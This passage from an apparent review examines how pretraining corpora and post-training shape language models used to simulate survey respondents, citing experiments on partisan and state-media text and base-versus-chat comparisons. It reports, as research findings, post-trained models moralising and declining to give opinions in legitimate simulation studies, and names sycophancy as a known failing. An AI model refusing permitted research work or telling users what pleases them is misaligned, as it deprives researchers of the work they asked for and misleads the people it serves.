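Filtering seems to have less effect on the balance between left and right. Dolmino 3 is smaller and more heavily filtered than Dolma 3, but its ratio of left- to right-leaning documents is only slightly lower (1.66 versus 1.77).

### Languages and countries

Spelling is a rough clue to where English text comes from. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and counted them in six pretraining corpora. American forms made up 73 to 87 percent of the spelling matches and 61 to 75 percent of the vocabulary matches. In 21 post-training datasets the American share averaged 76 percent, and none contained more British forms than American ones.

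A Nigerian or Indian writer may well use British spelling, so the British share covers much more than Britain. American spelling also does not prove that a writer is American. Even so, a researcher who prompts a model in English for "a 30-year-old man", meaning a man in Leeds or Lagos, should expect the unstated details to lean American.

Web addresses can also indicate where a text comes from. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, the largest audit of this kind, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a country or territory to each of the 30.9 billion documents in two widely used collections, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, and succeeded for 26 percent. The largest combination of language and place was British English, with 1.33 billion documents, which seems to conflict with the spelling results. This is probably because American sites mostly use .com addresses, which don't indicate a country, while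 British sites often use .uk.

When a page declared its region, even the labels with the highest confidence matched that region only 41 percent of the time. Al Ghussin and colleagues warn against reading any of the labels as an author's location.

Small places often depend on very few websites. Of the nearly 6,000 combinations of language and place with enough text to analyse, 34 percent got more than half their documents from a single web domain, and 83 combinations got all of them from one. Those single domains were typically multilingual portals or sites full of machine-translated text. A model that learns about a small country from such a site may learn to simulate its people from text that none of them wrote.

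Governments write some of the text that models are trained on. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified state media articles in pretraining corpora, covering 136 countries and 114 languages. When a model is prompted to simulate a citizen of a country with a controlled press, its answers may therefore partly reflect what the government wanted citizens to think.

### Text rarely names its author

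Slant, dialect, spelling and web address are proxies for who wrote each document, which is what an audit needs to establish. Even *AboutMe*, which relies on people's descriptions of themselves, left out race and gender because "about" pages rarely state them.

The substitutes can be badly wrong. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers of African American Language check 1,054 texts that the classifier had picked out from C4, a widely used web corpus. Many contained no features of the dialect and were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The annotators judged that 51 percent of the texts with such features in the filtered version of C4 were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to be by a human, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. About 12 percent of the texts the classifier had picked out in the filtered version shared substantial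 wording with hip-hop lyrics.

The audit measures how often a dialect appears, which is a poor guide to how much Black Americans wrote. For example, a Black lawyer's blog in mainstream English wouldn't count.

Wang and colleagues instead compared models' answers with those of group members and outsiders. Their 16 groups included the identities already described, three generations, and combinations such as Black women. They asked nine open-ended questions, though not every group got every question, and collected 100 answers from members, 100 from outsiders and 100 from each of the four models. After removing words that named the identity, they compared the answers by wording, by meaning and by ratings on a five-point scale. For one measure, they found the human answer closest to each model answer, once among members and once among outsiders.

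The models' tilt towards outsiders also appeared for groups larger than small minorities. On political questions, answers given as a woman were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 26 of 48 comparisons, and answers given as a member of Generation Z were in 27. Wang and colleagues suggest that the problem is worst for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. White people, for example, seldom mention being White.

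That explanation fits what Deas and colleagues saw in C4, but Wang and colleagues' experiment can't establish it because they examined answers, not training text. The comparisons also aren't independent, because six measures were calculated from the same answers. A paid volunteer told to imitate a blind person may also write something quite different from what sighted people write about blindness online.

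The models' answers also varied less than people's. Across 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of the five points on the rating scale. When answering as a non-binary person, the models often described having their pronouns ignored. Real non-binary participants brought up complications that the models missed. One wrote about misconceptions about pronouns and about who counts as non-binary, and another used both he/him and they/them. When the temperature was raised to 1.4, GPT-4 began producing nonsense, and its answers were still less varied than people's on three of the four measures.

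### From a whole corpus to one persona

A researcher can't predict how a model would answer as a Republican from the overall share of left-leaning text alone, even if an audit measures that share perfectly. Suppose 67 percent of a corpus's political text leans left. Democrats might have written 60 percent of the text and Republicans 40 percent, with 95 percent of Democrats' documents and 25 percent of Republicans' leaning left. Or each party might have written half, with 84 percent of Democrats' documents and 50 percent of Republicans' leaning left. A model that had learned the corpus perfectly would give left-leaning answers as a Republican a quarter of the time in the first case and half the time in the second.

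Working out which case applies requires measuring the slant of the text each group wrote, which in turn requires some way to identify who wrote it. Ceron and colleagues measured one stance per model on each issue, which leaves the question of personas open. Their comparison is more informative about how a model responds without an assigned persona.

Most leading laboratories also don't publish their corpora. Deas and colleagues couldn't examine the text behind GPT-4o or Llama 3, and the three model families that Ceron and colleagues tested are small and open. But silicon samples often come from closed commercial models, such as the GPT-4o-mini that Verasight used. For those models, a researcher has to assume that the hidden corpus resembles the open ones. Because the open corpora are similar to each other, that assumption is plausible for the broad political lean. It is much less plausible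 for text from a small country or a minority dialect, where one website or one filter can change most of the training text.

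## Experiments that change the training text

Ceron and colleagues found that models' opinions resemble their corpora, but they did not test whether changing a corpus changes the opinions. Other researchers have tested this by training copies of one model on different text and asking every copy the same questions. If the copies differ only in their training text, any difference in their answers comes from that text.

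Ideally, researchers would train each copy of the model from scratch, but this is expensive. Most instead take a finished model and continue its pretraining on extra text, which is usually all of one kind and is the last thing the model learns from. These experiments are therefore better at showing that text can change a model's opinions than at showing how much it shaped the opinions of any commercial model.

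### Scripted news

The most informative recent experiment is by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*. They used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, the connection strengths that training adjusts. Its original corpus contained relatively little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one of three kinds:

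- newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the first set by topic and date
- random Chinese web pages, excluding anything in the first two sets

They then asked 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and counted how often the retrained model's answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's. A result of 50 percent would mean no change. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the figure was almost 80 percent.

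All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so part of the effect came from adding Chinese text of any sort. But the scripted articles had the largest effect, and subject matter can't easily explain why they had more effect than the second set, which covered similar events. The original model and the one trained on web pages both answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, while the model trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

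Waight and colleagues found that 1.64 percent of documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open web corpus, shared long passages with state-scripted or state-curated news. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent, so a source that makes up a tiny part of a corpus can still supply much of its text on one subject.

Outsiders can't retrain commercial models, so the team compared the models' answers in two languages. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without being told which came from a Chinese prompt, and picked the Chinese one as more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time. This pattern fits the retraining experiment, where the effect was strongest in Chinese. But people who write in Chinese may also view China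 more favourably for reasons unrelated to scripted news, and the comparison can't distinguish the two explanations.

### Partisan text

Earlier experiments used American political text and much smaller models. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two 2019 models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six text collections of similar size. Three collections came from Reddit and three from news sites, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning collection from each source. They scored the models before and after this training on the political compass test, which has 62 statements and gives separate social and economic scores from −10 to 10. RoBERTa fills in missing words, so they gave it "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree".

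Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift the paper highlights was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text moved it by 0.64. Training for longer and on more partisan text did not push the model to either extreme.

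These modest shifts don't necessarily conflict with the 80 percent figure from the Chinese experiment, which counts every answer that became more favourable, however slightly. Llama 2 had also been trained on little Chinese text that could counteract the new articles. The compass test is also crude, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge criticisms of its vague statements and unclear scoring.

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) compared changing the training text with changing the prompt. They collected about 4.7 million tweets from committed Democrats and as many from committed Republicans, identifying both groups by the politicians they followed. They then made a GPT-2 model for each party, either by training the existing model further or by training a new one from scratch. Each model completed phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a classifier rated the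 completions as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers tested whether these ratings predicted which party's voters felt warmer towards each of 30 people and groups in an ANES survey from April 2020.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always answering "Democrats" | 70% |
| Ordinary GPT-2 with a partisan persona prompt | 72–77% |
| GPT-3 Curie with a partisan persona prompt | 83–93% |
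| GPT-2 trained from scratch on partisan tweets | 86–91% |
| GPT-2 with further training on partisan tweets | 85–97% |
| Searching the tweets by surname and rating them | 93% |

The ranges cover different wordings of the prompt. Ordinary GPT-2 barely beat a constant guess when prompted with "As a Democrat, I think". The models trained from scratch did much better, and their opinions could only have come from the tweets. A simple search of the tweets did about as well, which suggests that the models were mostly reproducing attitudes already visible in the text. In a check where the models picked words with less variety, 65 to 70 percent of the generated tweets were exact copies of text in the training data.

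Predicting which party likes someone more is an easy test for this purpose, because a model can rank the two parties correctly even if prolific writers distort its estimated percentages for both.

One result suggests that the models did reflect the mix of people on Twitter. Both rated Andrew Yang, a candidate in the 2020 Democratic presidential primary, quite highly, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the kind of people who use Twitter. This enthusiasm was already in the training tweets, where a direct search also ranked Yang first of 16 public figures among Democrats and third among Republicans.

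### One outlet's news and its audience

Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, tested whether a model trained on an outlet's news would answer like that outlet's audience. They started with BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words, because Google had trained it only on Wikipedia and books, text that included no online news. They then trained separate versions for CNN, Fox News, the New York Times and NPR, each on one week of the outlet's coronavirus articles from 2020, about 384 articles on average.

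Each version then filled in the blank in sentences based on Pew survey questions, such as whether closing most businesses was "necessary" or "unnecessary". The researchers took each version's probabilities relative to those of the original BERT and compared them with the answers of people who named that version's outlet as their main news source. The correlation was 0.458, compared with 0.274 for BERT without the news.

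Unaltered BERT gives the same answers for Fox viewers and NPR listeners, so its score of 0.274 must come from differences between questions. Some of the improvement may have a similar source, since any coverage from 2020 would have taught BERT about the pandemic. To show that the outlet mattered, the model trained on Fox would have to match Fox's audience better than it matched CNN's.

The method did much worse on consumer confidence, with an overall correlation of 0.104. The correlation was 0.376 on questions about how the country or local area had been doing, but negative on questions about how people's own circumstances had changed. A model can learn from news stories what people have heard about the economy, but seldom how a particular household's savings are doing.

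Chu and colleagues emphasise that their study doesn't measure causality. They controlled what the models learned from, but not what the survey respondents watched or read. People may choose outlets that already agree with them, so the news could help predict their opinions without having caused them.

### Tracing an answer to its source

To see where the models' answers came from, Chu and colleagues searched the training articles for sentences close in meaning to the claim that the coronavirus was a "minor" threat to Americans' health. Of the ten closest in each collection, more of Fox's than CNN's agreed with the claim, and the Fox model also gave "minor" a higher score. This suggests a link, but the similar sentences may not have affected the answers. Methods that measure each document's influence more accurately usually require too much computation for large networks.

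Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for phrases typical of the Chinese web. The models had therefore probably seen this material in training. Only the retraining experiment directly addresses whether it changed their opinions.

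Another approach is to follow a model's opinions while it trains. Waight and colleagues did this on a small scale by measuring favourability after every 6,400 documents. Researchers could do it over a whole pretraining run by putting the same questions to saved versions of an open model. If its opinions changed soon after the mix of text did, that would be good evidence of a link. Ceron and colleagues compared the finished OLMo 3 base model with versions from different stages of post-training, and found that the direction of its political stances stayed the same throughout.

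### Models that stop in 1930

Some researchers have trained models only on old text, replacing the whole corpus instead of adding to it. One reason is that modern models do poorly when asked to answer as if it were an earlier year. *ChronoCulture* (2026) tested six models on predicting how a country's survey answers changed over time, and found that their predictions differed little between years. Naming the year in the prompt did not reliably help.

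Further training on old text may not be enough either. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that modern models given such training could fool an automated judge, but people could still tell their output from real historical prose. The paper tentatively concludes that simulating historical views reliably may require pretraining on text from the period.

Talkie, with 13 billion parameters, is one of the largest models of this kind. According to Willison's *Introducing talkie* (2026), Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford created it and trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also released a modern twin, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, which has the same architecture and was pretrained on the same amount of text, taken from the web. This pair comes close to the ideal experiment because both models learned entirely from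 the text being compared. But the corpora differ in the type of text as well as its age, since Talkie's contains books, newspapers, patents and court cases, while its twin's contains web pages.

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared Talkie with GPT-5.5, a much newer and more capable OpenAI model. They turned old survey questions into unfinished sentences, including one from 1936 about whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband could support her. Then 240 people in the US and UK predicted whether their assigned model would call each situation good, bad or neither, and why.

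Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. Those who used Talkie lowered their rating from 5.49 to 4.66, while those who used GPT-5.5 lowered theirs only from 5.54 to 5.39. Talkie's answers evidently gave people a different picture of the past, though its style and more limited abilities may have contributed.

That picture could still be wrong. Yakura and colleagues state that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people believed at the time. *Chronologic* (2026) warns that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour. The weighting problem may well be worse for 1930 than for today, because a farm labourer then had few ways to publish an opinion and no social media. Comparing many of Talkie's answers with Gallup's results from the late 1930s would be a more direct test, although the polls came several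 years after Talkie's training text ends.

### Do persona answers change too?

Most of these experiments measured a model's answers without assigning it a persona, but silicon samples depend on answers given in character. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) did use personas in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They took 303 Egyptian respondents from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes, and matched each to an American of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. Models then answered 30 survey questions as each person.

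The most useful comparison is between LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta trained mainly on English, and AceGPT-Chat, which other developers made by training LLaMA-2-Chat further on Arabic and English. The figures below show how often each model gave exactly the real person's answer, excluding questions that the matched Egyptian and American answered the same way.

| Persona | Prompt language | LLaMA-2-Chat | AceGPT-Chat |
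|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | Arabic | 23.3% | 30.6% |
| Egyptian | English | 25.6% | 28.8% |
| American | English | 37.4% | 29.9% |
| American | Arabic | 36.0% | 25.5% |

On average, the further training raised accuracy for Egyptians by about 5 points and lowered it for Americans by 9. With partial credit for near misses, the gain for Egyptians was only 1.5 points and the loss for Americans was about 10. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the model lost some of its knowledge of American culture.

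The results are weaker evidence that AceGPT learned what Egyptians think. When a matched pair disagreed on a yes-or-no question, any answer that didn't match the American's matched the Egyptian's, so a model could improve on Egypt just by matching Americans less often. Both models are chat models, and the extra training may have changed how AceGPT follows instructions as well as what it knows. A third model of the same size, mT0-XXL, was trained on a more balanced mix of languages but did no better than AceGPT at matching Egyptians' answers.

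A shift in a model's default answers may carry over to its personas on some questions but not others. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, gave Llama-2-13B and a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, survey questions with and without a description of a real American respondent. For most questions, adding the persona barely changed how well the answers matched the survey, so new training text that shifted the default answers would probably shift the personas' answers too. But the distortions were much larger for a few questions and some under-represented groups. For those, a researcher would have to retrain the model and test the personas directly.

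## Models before and after post-training

Most silicon samples come from post-trained models, so the pretraining corpus isn't the only possible cause of their errors. A base model might represent many kinds of people reasonably well, and post-training might then make it answer every question like an assistant. Researchers can test this by giving the same task to a base model and its post-trained version. Both learned from the same corpus, so the corpus can't explain a difference between them, though it can still explain errors they share.

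### How post-training narrows answers

Developers want an assistant with predictable behavior and a consistent voice. In the mixture formula, a base model adjusts its estimate of who is speaking to fit the text so far. Kang and colleagues argue that after post-training, the personality part of that estimate hardly depends on the text. If so, a prompt to act as a farmer produces the Assistant playing a farmer, which may be quite different from a continuation of something a farmer wrote.

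Ratings can narrow the answers further. Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer answer A and 30 percent prefer B, and the model scores a point whenever it gives the answer its rater prefers. If it gives A with probability q, its expected score is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is highest at q = 1. Pretraining on text with the same split would instead have settled at q = 0.7. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits the effect, but the reward itself always favours the more common preference.

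Developers also train assistants to decline offensive requests and stay even-handed about politics. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* that this conflicts with what social scientists need. Some people dislike the other party or another religion, and a simulation that leaves this out misrepresents them.

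### The same models in conversation

Kang and colleagues compared seven base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families with their instruction-tuned versions. Each model read the start of a real conversation and wrote what one participant might say next, eight times per conversation.

One test used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was about as uncertain at each token as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely ones. If a model has learned how people write, then people's replies should be about as hard for it to predict as its own. These are the results on Reddit threads for four of the pairs:

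| Model | Base: human replies | Base: own replies | Post-trained: human replies | Post-trained: own replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2 | 19.3 | 23.2 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10.7 | 17.2 | 13.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9 | 16.5 | 32.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.3 | 21.2 | 86.0 | 3.3 |

After post-training, Qwen3-14B predicted its own replies very well and people's replies very poorly. The base models' own replies had perplexities roughly 30 to 60 percent higher than people's, so Kang and colleagues are a little generous in describing these models as close to parity. If anything, the base models' replies were too variable. Qwen's pattern after post-training also didn't hold everywhere. On WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, the post-trained Llama and Mistral models predicted human messages better than their own.

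The other main test, MAUVE, compares the whole set of people's replies with the whole set of the model's. It converts each reply into a list of numbers that reflects its content, groups similar replies, and checks whether the two sets fall into the groups in similar proportions. A model loses points for missing things people often write and for often writing things people rarely do. A score near 1 means the two sets are indistinguishable. The table gives the range of scores across six of the pairs.

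| Conversations | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit threads | 0.96–0.97 | 0.41–0.90 |
| WildChat (people and chatbots) | 0.86–0.97 | 0.46–0.87 |
| LMSYS-Chat (people and chatbots) | 0.82–0.95 | 0.59–0.83 |
| MultiWOZ (booking restaurants and similar tasks) | 0.62–0.71 | 0.35–0.75 |
| DialOp (planning a trip) | 0.46–0.64 | 0.08–0.49 |

The base models did much better on the first three collections. On MultiWOZ their advantage was smaller, and both post-trained Qwen2.5 models scored slightly higher than their base versions. Old Reddit threads may have been in the pretraining corpora, which would inflate the scores in the first row.

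Post-trained models repeated themselves more. Another measure estimates how many of the eight replies a model writes for one conversation are distinct. For Reddit conversations, the estimate was 6.2 to 6.5 for base models and 3.3 to 5.1 for post-trained ones.

In one example from DialOp, the traveller has a private list of wishes, and the other participant opens by asking how they are. The base model's reply, like the real person's, was only that they were fine. The post-trained model's reply was that they were good, plus an immediate request for places that were COVID-friendly and had outdoor seating. Across the collection, messages from people contained 0.9 wishes on average, those from base models 0.9 to 1.2, and those from post-trained models 2.8 to 6.6. A chatbot tested on users simulated by post-trained models would get far more help than real customers would give it.

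These results are about dialogue, not survey attitudes. A model could match Reddit users' replies perfectly and still be wrong about how many 30-year-old men want looser zoning rules.

### The same models on surveys and experiments

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using public opinion. They asked three base models and their post-trained versions 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey. The models answered in their own words as interviewees, either with no stated identity or as a member of one of six groups, such as Republicans or Protestants. Another language model then sorted the answers into the survey's four options. This avoids models' tendency to favour whichever option is labelled A.

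Error was measured as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the survey. The average error was about 0.26 for the base models and about 0.42 for the post-trained models. Post-training made every model worse for every group. But an even split, with a quarter of the answers on each option, would have had an error of 0.27, and the base models beat that in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They did better on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, beating the even split in 20 of 21.

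So post-training added a lot of error to an already poor simulation. Some of the original 0.26 may come from an unrepresentative corpus, but some must come from elsewhere, such as mistakes in sorting the answers. The models' training text also runs years past 2019, and opinions may have changed in that time.

Base models also shrank the differences between groups to about 70 percent of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them.

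An earlier comparison by Santurkar and colleagues, which used a wider range of Pew questions, found that OpenAI's models trained on human feedback matched the US public less well than its base models. Between the base model davinci and the feedback-trained text-davinci-003, similarity to people earning under $30,000 fell from 0.80 to 0.69, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For those earning $100,000 or more, it fell from 0.78 to 0.71. The drop was larger for the lower-income group, so the closer match shifted from poorer people to richer ones. The closest political group also changed, from moderates to liberals.

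Santurkar and colleagues note that these groups resemble the workers OpenAI said it hired to rate answers, who were mostly young and college-educated. The researchers don't claim that the raters caused the shift, because OpenAI hadn't published the data behind its commercial models. The two models may also differ in pretraining. A feedback-trained model from AI21 Labs stayed close to that company's base models, so the shift doesn't always follow feedback training.

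Much of text-davinci-003's poor fit came from a lack of variety in its answers. On most questions it gave one option a probability above 0.99. Its approval of Joe Biden, for example, was 99 percent. But the base models weren't representative either. Each of the 60 demographic groups in the study had opinions closer to the whole public's than any of the nine models did.

Post-training may even help when most people agree. *SimBench* (2025), a set of tests of simulated behaviour, found that instruction-tuned models did better than base models on questions with a clear consensus and worse on questions that divided people. The two did about equally well when human answers had a normalised entropy of 0.8, on a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (an even split). For a yes-or-no question, that is a split of about 76 to 24. A researcher who validates a chat model on questions with lopsided answers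 could therefore overestimate how well it simulates people.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison, and it covers behaviour rather than opinions. It collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability models gave to what each person did. In almost every pair of a base model and its post-trained version, the post-trained model predicted behaviour less well. The average effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, but they have been growing. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap rose from 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving.

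Binz and colleagues found that a model's top choice matched people's choices less often after post-training. Greater certainty alone would not cause this drop, so some of the content of the model's predictions must have changed too. The researchers suggest that people rely on rough rules and make predictable mistakes, and that training for correct answers removes these patterns from the model.

Further training doesn't have to make a model worse at predicting people's behaviour, and whether it does seems to depend on what the training rewards. Centaur, which researchers trained further on human choices from earlier experiments, predicted behaviour 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model on tasks that weren't in its training data.

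### Stating a 70/30 split and producing one

A simulation can fail because the model has learned the wrong proportions, or because it can't produce proportions that it has learned. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, separated these possibilities with a simple test of GPT-4o, a post-trained OpenAI model:

1. They told the model to choose A with 70 percent probability and B with 30 percent.
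2. They sent this request 200 times, each time as a new conversation. The model chose A every time.
3. They swapped the percentages. The model's answer moved from A to B, so it was using the instruction, but it still didn't produce a mixture.
4. They asked for the distribution itself in one reply. The model correctly gave 70 percent for A and 30 percent for B.

The same thing happened with other targets. When half the answers should have been 1 and the other half 5, the model always chose 1. When Jang and colleagues asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model chose 42 in 78 percent of replies. After they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 most often.

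Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. On some targets, the gap between the log probabilities of the model's top two options was 14, or odds of about 1.2 million to one. Sampling at temperature T divides that gap by T. Odds of 70 to 30 require a gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 17. OpenAI's maximum is 2, which would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

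The prompt in this test contained the right answer, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the failure. In a real silicon sample, the model has to supply the proportions itself. To test this, Jang and colleagues had the model answer each of 100 Pew questions as 100 personas. The combined answers had an average error of 0.46, compared with 0.22 when the model estimated the whole distribution in one reply without personas.

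They also repeated some persona prompts 50 times. For 57 percent of the combinations of persona and question, all 50 answers were the same. Such uniform answers can hide disagreement within a group, as when a model answers yes for every renter.

This could also explain why post-trained models exaggerate differences between groups. If 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of another say yes, giving each persona its group's most common answer turns a 40-point gap into a 100-point gap. But if the real figures are 70 and 55 percent, everyone in both groups says yes and the gap disappears.

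The wrong mix of personas didn't explain the result. When Jang and colleagues gave the personas the traits of people who had answered each question, the error was 0.48, not significantly different from before. Even on the 25 questions where the model's stated estimates were worst, the personas' error was higher, at 0.49 compared with 0.34 for the estimates.

A bad silicon sample is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the wrong proportions from the corpus. A model can also learn the figures from published polls, so a good stated estimate is weak evidence that the corpus contained a representative mix of people. An error of 0.22 is still large, since it means that 22 of every 100 answers would have to change.

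Meister and colleagues also found that stated percentages were more accurate. They call the difference the "knowledge-to-simulation gap" and measure it by how much the error grows when a model writes out 30 simulated answers instead. The error grew by 9 percent for GPT-3.5, 21 percent for GPT-4 and 44 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus. Part of the increase is due to chance, because even 30 random draws from the true distribution would have an average error of 0.115.

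In their biased-coin test, 30 flips written in one reply had roughly the right proportions, even though the probabilities for a single flip were far off. This fits what Jang and colleagues found. A model writing a list can take account of the flips already on it, whereas separate conversations all start with no earlier flips to consider.

Meister and colleagues also tested opinions that pollsters rarely ask about. They asked 346 people how likely they were to read books from a set of 235, and found that models matched groups' tastes in books less well than the groups' political and cultural views. This is what one would expect if models learn what groups think largely from published surveys.

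Meister and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so their results can't show what caused the gap. Jang and colleagues tested base models too, using five target distributions. After post-training, average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. There were exceptions. For example, the post-trained Llama reproduced a 70/30 split better than its base model did.

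In OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from each stage of training, the error grew at each stage of post-training. It was 0.24 in the base model, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. More training of other kinds didn't have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 pretrained on trillions of extra tokens, largely computer code, did slightly better than the original base model.

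They then kept the prompt the same and applied varying amounts of the change that post-training had made to a model's connection strengths. The error rose as they applied more of the change. This is good evidence that post-training causes much of the collapse, at least in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. But post-training worsened a weakness that already existed. Every base model also failed on both of the more complicated targets, which had unequal shares for five options.

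### What base models do badly

Researchers might avoid the damage from post-training by using base models. Lyman and colleagues, a team that includes several of the people who first proposed silicon samples, tested this with six base models and their post-trained versions and found mixed results.

In the first study, models completed sentences in which a speaker stated an identity and an attitude, such as being gay and disliking straight people, and then began to give an opinion. Base models almost never refused, moralised or spoke as an AI. Given the same sentences, post-trained models moralised in about 40 percent of their replies and spoke as an assistant in about two-thirds. Telling them not to do this made it less common, but they still spoke as an assistant in nearly a quarter of their replies.

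A third of the prompts stated a dislike, and about a third of the base models' answers were negative, compared with 9 percent of the post-trained models'. The post-trained models were also less likely to give opinions about people whose favourite colour was orange, green or purple, so the effect wasn't limited to sensitive subjects.

The second study compared the models with 1,322 Americans who had each listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. Here the post-trained models almost never refused, and they followed the instructions better than the base models did. Most base models wrote four words and then kept generating text, sometimes adding a new task. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) similarly reports that base models gave far more invalid answers than instruction-tuned ones when asked for the number of a survey option.

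The content of the lists was harder to judge. Base models' lists were more negative than people's, and post-training made them too positive. It also brought models closer to people in how often they mentioned social groups, but further from them in how often they used extreme words. Both people and base models used more negative words for Republicans than for Democrats. Post-training greatly reduced that difference, which may be good in an assistant but makes the model less representative of the public.

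Kang and colleagues propose a "tandem model" that combines the two kinds of model. A base model writes several possible replies, and a post-trained model chooses one without editing it. The base model provides variety, and the post-trained model rejects replies that are off topic or inconsistent with what the speaker wanted.

When Mistral's base model wrote candidate replies and Qwen3-14B chose among them, the MAUVE score on Reddit was 0.93, slightly below the base model's 0.97 but well above the 0.78 that Qwen3-14B got by itself. On MultiWOZ, this combination scored 0.87, better than any single model, but using Qwen3's own base model as the writer gave only 0.40. A tandem model can't choose a reply that the base model never generates, so it can't simulate people who are missing from the corpus.

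### Which problems start in the corpus

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, list five challenges for simulating people:

- **Diversity:** the answers vary less than people's do.
- **Bias:** the model is systematically wrong about particular groups.
- **Sycophancy:** it gives answers that please the user, at the cost of accuracy.
- **Alienness:** it matches people's answers on the surface but produces them in an unhuman way.
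- **Generalization:** it becomes inaccurate in situations unlike those that researchers have already studied.

Kang and colleagues claim that the first four are "direct and expected consequences of post-training" and that base models don't share them. They are probably right about sycophancy, which Anthis and colleagues also attribute to instruction tuning. Kang and colleagues also have a good case on diversity. Anthis and colleagues blame the pretraining objective as well as post-training, but ideal pretraining preserves minority answers, and in the matched comparisons most of the narrowing happens after pretraining.

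The claim is much weaker for bias, because a base model still reflects whatever mix of people wrote its corpus. The MAUVE scores can't show whether that mix is representative, since the human replies also came from people who write online. Surveys are a better test, and the base models' answers fell well short of matching those of real populations.

Alienness also starts in pretraining. Anthis and colleagues trace it partly to training on what people say on the internet rather than everything they do. Models also show stronger correlations between personality traits than people do, which Kang and colleagues attribute to how rarely text contains the necessary combinations of words. They add that base models struggle to "unknow" facts that a less educated speaker wouldn't have learned.

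Developers rarely release the base versions of their most capable models, so outsiders can't compare the base and post-trained versions of most commercial models used for silicon samples. If GPT-4o-mini's answers misrepresent renters' opinions, a researcher can measure the error but can't tell how much of it was there before post-training.

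## Comparisons with opinion surveys

Researchers measure how far a silicon sample is from the public by asking real people the same question and subtracting one set of percentages from the other. The differences alone don't explain the error, but their pattern across groups and topics can suggest causes. For example, a model trained on too much text by liberals should make different errors from one that answers at random.

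### The first comparisons

Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 had learned many specific biases, each tied to a kind of person, rather than one general slant. They expected the right persona prompt to bring out the matching group's answers, a property they named "algorithmic fidelity". GPT-3's answers had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 with the votes people reported in ANES surveys from 2012 to 2020, according to the summary in *AI-generated survey data*, but the method failed for independents.

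The prompts included party, which almost determines how Democrats and Republicans vote, so GPT-3 could predict most people's votes correctly from party alone. Its predictions for independents had to rely on traits like age and race, which predict votes much less well.

Santurkar and colleagues moved from votes to opinions and introduced a score for how closely a model matches a population. If a question has k options in order, and F(i) is the share of answers at option i or below, the score for that question is

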